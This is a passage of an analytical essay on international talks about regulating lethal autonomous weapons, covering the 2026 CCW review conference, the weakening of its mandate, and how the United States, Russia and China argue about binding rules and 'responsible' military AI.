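The American position has barely changed in that time, under presidents of both parties. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a paper for the group's meeting that November, called the existing law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. In December 2021 an American official rejected a binding agreement and proposed a code of conduct instead, according to SpaceWar's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021).

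Russia was the more obstructive of the two in 2021. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russia and a few other delegations, particularly India and Cuba, opposed most of the group's draft report. The Belgian chair had to issue it as his own summary.

In 2023 the parties told the group to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, from a treaty to a code of conduct, so this wording postponed the main dispute, over what form the agreement should take. The group's Dutch chair then wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW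 GGE* (2026) put the number of supporting countries above 70.

The group's last session ended on 4 September 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that day that diplomats were unsure of any agreement. The group adopted a report by consensus (United Nations, 2026), but only after cuts to the draft. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation, which found that American and Russian representatives had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the negotiations. The 42 countries had therefore offered to negotiate on the basis of a stronger text than the one the group adopted.

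### Four proposals

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The conference could give the expert group a new mandate, and governments arrived with four main ideas of what that mandate should be.

| Proposed by | Result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol | One year |
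| The conference's Swiss chair | A legally binding protocol | Two years |
| Britain, France and Germany | A negotiated instrument that might or might not be binding | Not reported |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | Five years |

Most of these details come from The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report from the opening day. Its source for the British, French and German option is Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch. Russia had not stated a public position, although it had resisted binding rules before.

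The seven countries and the chair differed only about the timetable. The larger disagreement was over whether an agreement should be legally binding, and the European powers stood somewhere between the chair and Washington. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account, which places them closer to Washington and lists Britain, France and Germany with South Korea, Japan and Turkey as countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

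### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference lost time from the start because Russia blocked the agenda on Monday in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). A senior Western diplomat had told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, which attends as an observer, from speaking. Russia had used a similar tactic in 2024, when it refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless other states restricted observers, so the delegates met informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024).

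*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of what he reports is informal talk from outside the meetings. But the wording changes he describes are specific, and news reports from the conference agree with the main ones. A clear majority had backed the chair's plan early in the week.

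| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly restates existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
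| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

The conference adopted the last version just before five in the morning. Under the new mandate, the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. The group will then recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Any party can block a protocol at that stage too.

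Diplomats who "elaborate" a text by consensus will do much the same work as if they were negotiating one. The verb was also already in the group's 2021 mandate, which was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reprinted in United Nations, 2022). Most of the progress since then has been in what the group is asked to elaborate, which went from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. The Swiss government could fairly call this a step forward, but the ICRC also had good reason to regret that the conference had set no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

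The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious, because that phrase described what the instrument would contain. Without it, the group could spend two years on a list of good practices and still fulfil its mandate. It was also an odd phrase to reject, since the CCW's full title refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions" on the use of certain weapons.

### Who objected to what

Russia objected to the agenda, to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Other delegates suspected a tactic, since a diplomat who claims to have no freedom to compromise can leave the concessions to everyone else. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), another Reuters report, says that Russia repeatedly took the floor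 on Friday with objections and minor amendments. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while American delegates sought a text everyone could accept.

The United States had opposed a binding protocol from the start, and Løvold holds it and Russia responsible for weakening the text during the week. But he reports only Russian objections to the two o'clock draft. By then the draft no longer promised a binding result, and it required consensus, so the United States had little reason to oppose it. Opposition from both countries can explain why the protocol disappeared, but only Russia's seems to explain the last two deletions.

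The United States might have rejected the two o'clock draft even if Russia had accepted it, and so might Israel, which also opposes binding rules. Under a consensus rule, a government can stay quiet while another objects, and nobody finds out what it would have done otherwise.

Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, but this is truer of Russia. The United States wanted five years and a commitment to a non-binding text. It got two years, and the talks left open whether the text would be binding. The result is closest to the British, French and German proposal, but without its promise to negotiate.

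### The American and Russian arguments

The United States set out its case in a working paper on 4 November, which Edwards (2026) quotes and summarises for Newsweek in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The working paper starts from the 2017 position that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that a treaty is unnecessary.

The law of war covers autonomous weapons, but its general rules may not be specific enough. It also covered landmines and lasers before governments wrote special rules for both. The ICRC thinks the general rules don't sufficiently address the particular risks of autonomous weapons. In 2024 the United States told the UN that the experts did not need a working definition, because the law applies to any weapon. But it conceded that states expected different outcomes because they had different weapons in mind, so the general law had evidently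 not settled which weapons they were discussing.

The paper also argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, the two faults the CCW exists to address. This is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against narrower proposals. For example, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A government could believe that most autonomous weapons are lawful and still agree to ban these two kinds.

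The United States argues that non-binding rules are more flexible because states can adopt them sooner and update them as the technology changes. This is true in principle, since no parliament has to ratify them. But the United States asked for five years to write such rules, while Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The same flexibility also makes non-binding rules easy to drop, as the American declaration of 2023 showed.

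Another argument is that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would apply only to the countries that ratified it. This comes closest to the fear of restraining oneself alone, but Edwards reports it as a point about keeping the law uniform, not as a warning that rivals would take advantage. Non-binding rules would not produce uniformity either, since some armies would follow them and others would not.

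Finally, the paper says that states would defeat the CCW's humanitarian purpose if they "hamper responsible innovation", because "appropriate use" of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. Autonomy may well do so, since a weapon that recognises its target could be less likely than an unguided shell to hit a nearby house. But a treaty could permit appropriate uses and forbid the others, so the argument applies only to rules that fail to distinguish between the two. The paper's use of "responsible" also differs from the contrast the American commission drew in 2021, because the quoted passages don't claim that rivals innovate irresponsibly.

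Russia's papers are blunter. The Russian Federation (2024) told the CCW's annual meeting that existing international law applies fully to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be adapted" to them. The Russian Federation's *Statement by Russia* praises the expert group for balancing humanitarian concerns with states' "legitimate defence interests", and calls it counterproductive to move the discussion elsewhere, including to other UN bodies. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) says Russia voted against the General Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons because they pursued an "unacceptable goal". Russia thus prefers to keep the discussion in the CCW, the one forum where it has a veto, which it uses.

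### Who says they fear falling behind

In these arguments, neither the United States nor Russia mentions a fear of falling behind. Russia's phrase "legitimate defence interests" comes closest, but it means only that Russia thinks the weapons are useful. The motive appears in other people's descriptions. In 2023 Breaking Defense wrote that "in essence" the United States feared a treaty would hobble the countries that complied with it, but this was the reporter's interpretation. The State Department itself said that it was not the right time to negotiate and pointed to basic disagreements among states. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Russia and the United States want "a freer hand" to develop such weapons. That may be right, but the wording is the agency's, and it does not mention either country's fear of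 the other.

The official papers don't mention the fear, but that is weak evidence that it is absent. American officials express it at home, as Hegseth did in "speed wins", and a diplomat has good reason to leave it out of a legal paper, where it would persuade only those already convinced. Still, the reasons Washington gives would hold even if Russia and China were certain to keep a treaty. They don't depend on *p*, the chance that a rival complies, so no system of inspection could address them. Confidence-building is therefore the wrong remedy if those reasons are sincere. If they are a cover for another motive, we can learn little from the papers about what it is.

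Russia and the United States both refused the treaty. In a strictly zero-sum contest between two states, they should never both have reason to refuse the same treaty, because one that hurt one state would help the other by the same amount. Each might have expected the other to cheat, or they might have wanted the weapons for use against somebody else. Russia is at war with Ukraine, and American forces used AI-assisted targeting in Iran.

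American policy is easier to explain in zero-sum terms if China is the rival. According to the Guardian, China was among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, which might restrict it little because it defines unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. American officials could have seen that as a Chinese gain, though they did not say so. They did say that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that same week. The United States was willing to raise the subject with its main competitor while resisting a treaty with 127 other parties, which suggests that it objected at least partly to binding multilateral rules.

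### How many states want binding rules

Campaigners and reporters cite several totals for the supporters of regulation, and these measure different things.

| States | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 163 | Supporters of the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026 |
| 130 | Countries that Stop Killer Robots lists as favouring a binding instrument |
| 98 | States that supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one, halfway through the review conference |
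| More than 70 | States ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text |

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the largest figure, but for the kind of support that requires the least commitment from a government. Resolutions of this kind create no legal obligation, and a country can vote for one while preferring a non-binding agreement. The CCW has 128 members, so at least 35 of the supporters had no say in the decision in Geneva.

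The figure of 98 is closer to the question the conference faced, but it combines governments that wanted a treaty with governments that would only have agreed to negotiate one. If all 98 are CCW parties, they make up about three quarters of the membership, leaving out 30 parties. Stop Killer Robots counts only about a dozen opponents, so a fair number of governments apparently took no clear position. The smallest figure reflects the firmest commitment, because those states had accepted a particular text as a starting point.

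Journalists' descriptions add to the confusion. The Guardian's report includes "European and NATO states" among those supporting or willing to accept a new protocol, but also lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among those resisting binding law. Those governments may have changed their positions during the week, or been willing to discuss a protocol they did not want. Either way, a majority of some kind clearly existed. Its size could not decide the outcome under the consensus rule, but it would matter a great deal to anyone planning a treaty elsewhere.

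### Ukraine

If fear of an unrestrained rival makes governments refuse limits, Ukraine should have been among the firmest opponents. It is fighting Russia, which accepts no such limit, and it depends on drones that the enemy tries to jam, which makes autonomy especially valuable to it. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that wants a treaty, told Reuters that media had reported early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. (Edwards cautions that much of the AI in that war helps human operators find targets and does not attack without their approval.)

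The Guardian lists Ukraine among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a protocol. This could mean that Ukraine wanted binding rules or only that it would not block them. It was not one of the seven countries that proposed a one-year negotiation. The safest reading is that Ukraine was willing to see a protocol negotiated but had not accepted any limit on the weapons it is using now.

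Ukraine's support for a negotiation is less at odds with its arming than it seems. In the assurance game, a state that expects its rival to arm should arm too, as Ukraine is doing. Supporting a negotiation leaves it free to continue, since it could later decline to ratify the result. Ukraine may also have predicted that Russia would block the talks, in which case its support gave up nothing and pleased the European governments it relies on for help. Or it may expect an acceptable protocol to allow the weapons it most needs, such as drones that finish an attack on a tank after losing their radio link.

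Ukraine has tried to suspend the Mine Ban Treaty, so its support for talks in Geneva should not be taken as a promise. That support still counts against the claim that a dangerous rival forces a government to reject talks. The United States is far safer than Ukraine and was more reluctant to negotiate. Danger may explain why a country builds autonomous weapons, but its refusal to discuss rules for them must have another cause.

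### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold thinks that states serious about autonomous weapons must now pursue rules outside the CCW. They could negotiate through the General Assembly or hold a conference of their own, as they did for landmines and again for cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area). The Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) records that a group of governments meeting in Oslo in February 2007 promised to conclude a binding ban by 2008, and they met that deadline.

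No single country could veto such a process, and it could include countries outside the CCW. The Future of Life Institute (2024) counted 66 such UN members. Some of them resent being left out, and on the last day in Geneva the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-members. The institute also argues that a treaty is possible despite tension between the great powers, because governments agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. Those examples are encouraging for arms control in general but poor ones for this option, because the United States and the Soviet Union took part in both.

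One objection to the treaty is that it would bind the states that worry people least. None of the seven countries that led the push in Geneva is preparing to fight a major power on its own border, and only Belgium belongs to NATO. Most of them would lose little by giving up autonomous weapons. Russia, the United States and Israel would stay out, and the six countries that resisted binding rules, according to the Guardian, might too.

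Cluster munitions illustrate the gap this can leave. In statements archived with the *Opening Statement at the 14th Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, American diplomats said that the major users and producers outside the Oslo treaty held 85 to 90 percent of the world's stockpiles. The conservative critics Groves and Bromund (2011) went further in *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, calling the treaty an unverifiable and unenforceable exercise in "moral suasion".

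Moral pressure can still work for a time, as it did for years with American policy on landmines. Stigma may be weaker for autonomous weapons because their use is hard to prove. Stigma would probably work best against weapons designed to hunt people, because manufacturers have to tell customers what a weapon does. Norinco's 1995 leaflet for a laser weapon gave campaigners evidence before anyone had used the weapon.

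A treaty negotiated elsewhere might also change what the major powers accept within the CCW. Once the Oslo treaty existed, the United States argued for a binding CCW protocol on cluster munitions, describing it as the only chance of bringing the big producers under legally binding "prohibitions and regulations". On autonomous weapons, where there is no rival treaty, it prefers a non-binding text. The United States may instead have supported the protocol, which the parties never adopted, because its milder rules would have legitimized some weapons that the Oslo treaty outlaws. Even so, the episode suggests that Washington's preference for non-binding rules depends partly on whether a rival treaty exists.

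Supporters could pursue both routes, since the expert group's new mandate, which ends in 2028, does not prevent them from starting talks elsewhere before then. The main drawback is that small foreign ministries with few arms control specialists would have to divide their attention. A separate treaty would also give reluctant governments an excuse to do less in the expert group, although they have usually done little in its twelve years of talks even without one.

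## How China and Russia describe responsible military AI

Chinese and Russian officials, like American ones, present their own military AI as careful and a rival's as reckless. China calls for "prudent and responsible" use and criticises the United States for falling short of it. Russia rejects the word "responsible" as a Western invention but makes a similar claim, that its forces strictly obey the law of war. The two governments agree less about the rules than about the United States. China says it wants a treaty against some autonomous weapons, while Russia wants no new law.

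### China and "absolute military advantage"

China set out its position in a 2021 Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, which it submitted to the previous CCW review conference. The paper asked all countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI and never to use it to start a war or pursue hegemony. The paper also said that weapons should stay under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It called on governments to train operators, make humans ultimately responsible, and avoid fielding technologies too early if the consequences could be serious. Most of these points would have fitted into the American declaration of 2023.

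A country can oppose "absolute" advantage and still seek an advantage, and in its paper China expects governments to keep developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence. Whichever country is ahead would also have to give up the most to follow the principle. China could adopt it in 2021 without giving anything up, whereas American leaders had made superiority an explicit aim. In 2014 Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, wanted to "sustain and advance America's military dominance for the 21st century", as quoted in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023).

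The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has one sentence on military AI, which repeats the call for prudence. Much of the rest is about access to the technology. It says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it objects to "exclusive groups" and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It names no country, but American controls on chip exports are the obvious target. The complaint may be justified, but it doesn't address how armies use AI.

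China's latest statement is a white paper on arms control from November 2025, its first in twenty years. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that, unlike the white papers of 1995 and 2005, it has a whole chapter on "leading" the governance of emerging fields, including AI. In the text published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China promises that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and says in the same sentence that it will advance its military AI in line with its own needs and with "global military revolution trends". Those trends must include what the United States is fielding, so China is arming at least partly in response to a rival. China publishes too little to show whether this amounts to an arms race.

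The white paper also illustrates Jervis's point about empathy. China says that it develops missiles only for self-defence and aims them at no country in particular. It calls Golden Dome, the American missile defence project, a reckless pursuit of "absolute security" and promises to counter anything that threatens its core interests. An American official could write the same paragraphs with the countries swapped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* finds that China "tries hard" to reconcile its growing arsenal with its image as a responsible power.

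For outer space, China calls a legally binding agreement "the fundamental solution", and for biological weapons it wants a binding protocol with verification. On military AI it asks only for a "governance framework based on broad consensus". The difference may just be one of emphasis, since Just Security reports that China's public position still favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. But Bode and colleagues, who observed the expert talks in Geneva, saw no great urgency among the Chinese delegates to get one.

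### Which weapons China would ban

The value of China's support for a treaty depends on what the treaty would prohibit. In the People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it proposed that governments prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It had given much the same definition of the weapons to ban in 2018. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

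1. Lethality means that the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill. Nearly all weapons do, though surveillance drones and jammers don't.
2. Autonomy means that no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task". If a soldier steers a drone to the battlefield and lets it find its own way for the last kilometre, a person has controlled part of the task, and the drone arguably escapes the definition.
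3. Impossibility of termination means that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. This is less exotic than it sounds, because soldiers cannot call back many ordinary missiles either. But an army could avoid the condition by fitting an off switch, even one that stops working as soon as the enemy jams the radio.
4. Indiscriminate killing means that the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A drone that looks for tanks does not do this. Read literally, neither does a drone that looks for men with rifles and often mistakes farmers for them. The law of war already forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons, so this condition largely confines the ban to things that are illegal anyway.
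5. Evolution means that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what humans expect. Armies test weapons in order to know what they will do, so they have little reason to want one like this.

China suggests banning only weapons that have all five characteristics. The table applies these characteristics to some weapons that exist or that armies could plausibly build.

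| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buried anti-personnel landmine | Yes | Yes, once laid | Usually | Yes | No |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Yes | No | Often | No | No |
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode, with an operator watching | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No |
| Drone that finishes its attack on a tank after losing its radio link | Yes | No | Yes, once the link is lost | No | No |
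| Drone sent to search an area for people, with no radio link | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No |

None of them meets the definition. The landmine comes closest and falls outside the ban only because it does not learn. The best-known suspected use of an autonomous weapon would not meet the definition either. According to Bode and colleagues, a UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones might have hunted down retreating fighters in Libya on their own. The manufacturer replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. Even if the panel was right, nothing suggests that the drones had taught themselves new functions.

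The requirement that a weapon evolve narrows the ban the most. Without it and the condition about indiscriminate killing, the ban would cover lethal weapons that act without human control and that nobody can stop. This would include the people-hunting drone in the last row, which at least some armies might want. The two conditions are also an odd combination, because a weapon that attacks everything in its path would gain little from learning.

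China's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter, requiring that humans always control them and can suspend them at any time. The people-hunting drone is therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable. China would let each country choose its own measures for weapons outside the ban. Its position would be one of the toughest in Geneva if it instead proposed to ban every weapon that fell short of "acceptable". A generous reader could treat the definition of unacceptable weapons as a starting point for negotiation, because China invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But China also says that the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon are "not limited to" these five, which could make the ban even narrower.

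China's model is the protocol that banned blinding lasers. Both that ban and China's definition of unacceptable weapons are narrow, but the ban covered weapons that an American company and a Chinese company were already making, while China's definition would not cover any weapon that an army is known to have.

Bode and colleagues think that China supports a ban mainly because it fears technologically superior adversaries, and that a treaty could constrain the United States. The fear is plausible, since Chinese analysts watched American forces defeat Iraq quickly in 1991 and then use drones across the Middle East. But a treaty with this definition would not constrain the United States, because it would not cover American weapons either. A simpler explanation is that supporting the ban improves China's standing with the many governments that want one, without requiring it to give up any weapon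 it wants. In the assurance game, a promise to give up something nobody wants is very little evidence about *p*, the chance that China would keep a limit that put it at a disadvantage.

### Russia's case for existing law

In a 2025 submission to the UN, Russia said it saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions on weapons that use AI. It argued that the law of war already applies to these weapons and that governments can address any concerns by following it faithfully. It said its armed forces "adhere strictly" to that law and have had a policy on AI weapons since 2022. It also warned against sorting weapons into "bad" and "good" based on the political preferences of a group of states.

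Russia's working paper for the UN's June 2026 talks on military AI is harder to reconcile with the claim that existing law suffices. In it, the Russian Federation (2026) called a "unified and clear understanding" of how the law applies to military AI a "necessary precondition" for states to fulfil their obligations, but also said that governments were at the very beginning of their discussions. If governments still lack that understanding, existing law is not yet enough. Russia could reply that governments need to interpret the law rather than add to it, a respectable position that some Western lawyers share about other technologies.

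But Russia rejects many of the ideas that would make the interpretation specific. It considers ethics and human rights law "counterproductive" in this debate. In 2025 it refused to discuss "meaningful human control", and in a 2026 paper it called "reliability, explainability and traceability" subjective. Yet the same paper lists reliability among the advantages of AI and recommends "increasing reliability" as a way to keep weapons under human control. Each state would decide what form that control takes. States would also review the legality of their own new weapons, with no duty to tell anyone the result.

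Russia insists that any dialogue proceed by consensus. It says talks on bans would be premature until governments agree on a "basic language", starting with a definition of AI. Russia could therefore delay those talks indefinitely by refusing to agree on the definition. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) describes similar delay at the November review conference. The consensus rule has a real justification, because countries that fear hostile majorities will not join a body that can outvote them on their own defence. China's Global AI Governance Initiative also asks for decisions by consensus.

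Russia's preferred forums are the CCW's expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission, which both work by consensus. Just Security says that suggesting the commission may be "mischievous", because American opposition had already kept it from meeting formally in 2026. Russia could therefore look constructive with little risk that anyone would accept the offer. Russia dismissed a new working group as too expensive because the UN is short of cash.

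### Russia's exclusion from REAIM

Russia uses its harshest language for the REAIM summits, which it calls "destructive". It says a narrow circle of states draws up standards there and will then impose them on everyone else as "ready-made solutions". Russia is correct that it had no say in the summit texts, because the hosts excluded it for invading Ukraine. It is also correct that the hosts took the subject from the summits to the General Assembly.

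The rest of the complaint is weaker. The hosts left out only Russia, and 85 governments came to the 2026 summit, which is not a narrow circle. Russia's description of the organisers as "a group of Western States" is also inaccurate, because South Korea helped found the process and Kenya will host the next summit. The texts are not binding, and Russia argued and voted in the General Assembly like any other member.

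Russia's criticism of the word "responsible" is much better. It says that nobody has settled "who determines, and by what criteria" whether a state's use of AI is responsible. Western scholars made nearly the same objection at the first summit. Russia goes further, claiming that the standards would give those who wrote them "complete freedom of action" while holding back "undesirable" countries. This framing is almost purely zero-sum. If that were true, the United States should have welcomed the standards, but it declined to endorse the latest set.

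Russia's alternative does not solve the problem Russia identifies, because a state that chooses its own form of human control and does not share its weapons reviews is still the only judge of whether it is behaving properly.

China shares Russia's dislike of exclusive groups but agrees with its legal position less than Moscow suggests. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) that military AI should "respect and protect human dignity and human rights", a subject that Russia considers inappropriate for these talks. The Decoder reported that after an earlier meeting on military AI in Beijing, the Russian statement stressed how close the two countries' approaches were, while the Chinese statement did not mention military AI.

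### Accusations in Geneva

Russia wrote its paper for talks held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Although they were called "informal exchanges", the talks were the most formal UN process on military AI so far, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to anything binding.

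The United States did not attend, and China and Russia both took advantage of its absence. China accused it of weak oversight of its AI companies, while Russia said pointedly that a dialogue needed all the big powers, according to Just Security. China's ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an irreversible trend and spoke of the importance of its "responsible military use", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). An American delegation had used almost the same phrase a year earlier when it claimed that the United States set the "global gold standard".

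Chinese officials had been blunter in March. A defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, was asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI and had used AI tools against Venezuela and Iran. He criticised "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", according to China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026).

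In a Beijing Daily commentary summarised in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Jin Liang says that the United States poses as a "responsible user of AI" to shift pressure onto its competitors. Jin says China did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text because it is catching up quickly and needs "strategic space" to develop its own systems, and because both countries worry that an adversary would cheat, which Jin calls a "classic prisoner's dilemma".

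Jin expresses this fear of falling behind more openly than China's diplomats do. The official account of the Chinese delegation's speech at the summit gives no reason for the refusal. Jin also describes the text inconsistently, both as a possible restraint on China and as "lacking practical binding force".

Careful and careless governments would both call themselves responsible, so the claim should hardly change anyone's estimate of *p*. Accusing the other side of recklessness can still do harm within the accusing country, whether that is China, Russia or the United States.

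### The Russian resolution of November 2026

Russia's latest AI initiative at the UN is a resolution that concerns only non-military uses of AI in development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved the Russian draft in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The text affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together and addresses support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly had approved the panel's members, one of whom is Russian, in February over American objections, as Lederer reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

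The opponents did not say that the resolution would make AI more dangerous. The United States complained that it favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural objections. On the other side, Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful part in setting the rules. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, told Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future. (Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, counts 42 abstentions instead of 47.)

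They were arguing about who should write the rules and where. That contest is closer to zero-sum than most arms control, because if one government gets more say over a text, the others get less. But a rule that prevents accidents protects a country whether or not its diplomats drafted it, so governments that care mainly about authorship may turn down rules that would make them safer.

Russia demands consensus on military AI but accepted 79 votes for this text, or 43 percent of those cast if abstentions count. Britain told the committee that the text lacked consensus. Accepting this result looks hypocritical of Russia, but less so given that the committee decided 12 of its 13 texts that day by recorded vote. Russia's demand for consensus also follows the custom of many arms control bodies. The full General Assembly is due to consider the resolution in December.

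### What the three countries do

Bode and colleagues argue that armies set norms through the weapons they build and use, regardless of what their diplomats say. They give the example of air defence, where armies automated more of target selection over decades, until some operators had only a few seconds to veto an attack. This level of human control became normal although no treaty endorsed it. China, Russia and the United States now all let each state decide how much human control over its own weapons is enough. China refers to each country's "national situation", Russia to the discretion of states, and the United States to "appropriate" human judgement, where it has called "appropriate" a flexible term.

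In early 2023, when Bode and colleagues compared the three, China was exporting and displaying a growing range of armed drones. Some were loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving onto a target, and these could reportedly fly and locate targets on their own. China had published no national law against fully autonomous weapons. It has since gone further in pursuing military AI. APLN's *China and the Future of AI Warfare*, a summary of research by Jingdong Yuan, describes an aggressive shift towards AI in the Chinese military to gain "a decisive edge" over the United States. Chinese analysts see a chance to "overtake on a curve". Yuan (2026) thinks armed forces with more advanced AI have clear advantages over the rest.

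By contrast, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026). Analysts do not speak for the government, and a country may want an edge without wanting the "absolute" advantage that China condemns. Still, an American planner would find it hard to tell these aims apart in time to respond.

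The United States has the most detailed public rules of the three and in 2012 was among the first countries to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons. It has also used AI extensively in war. Klare reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. This supports China's charge that the United States uses AI extensively, but not its charge that algorithms had the power of life and death, because a system that helps identify a target does not necessarily decide whether to attack it.

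American conduct at the UN is harder to reconcile with the "gold standard" claim. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua summary of the Washington Post's investigation, reports that in September American and Russian diplomats removed several requirements from the expert group's text, including that weapons work predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics, and that humans review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Several of the deleted safeguards resembled rules in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, so the United States may have objected to writing them into an international text rather than to the safeguards themselves. It still helped to remove standards that others could have used to judge its rivals.

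Russia's record is the worst of the three. Russia told the expert group that compliance with the law of war was a priority and that AI could make attacks more precise. Bode and colleagues compare this with the missile strike on Vinnytsia in July 2022. Russia claimed that "high-precision" weapons had hit a meeting of Ukrainian officers, but the missiles struck a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians. Observers at the time thought Russian forces were making little use of AI, so the strike is not evidence that AI weapons are indiscriminate. But Russia's argument against new rules assumes that states will follow existing ones in good faith, and its conduct in Ukraine gives other governments little reason to rely on that.

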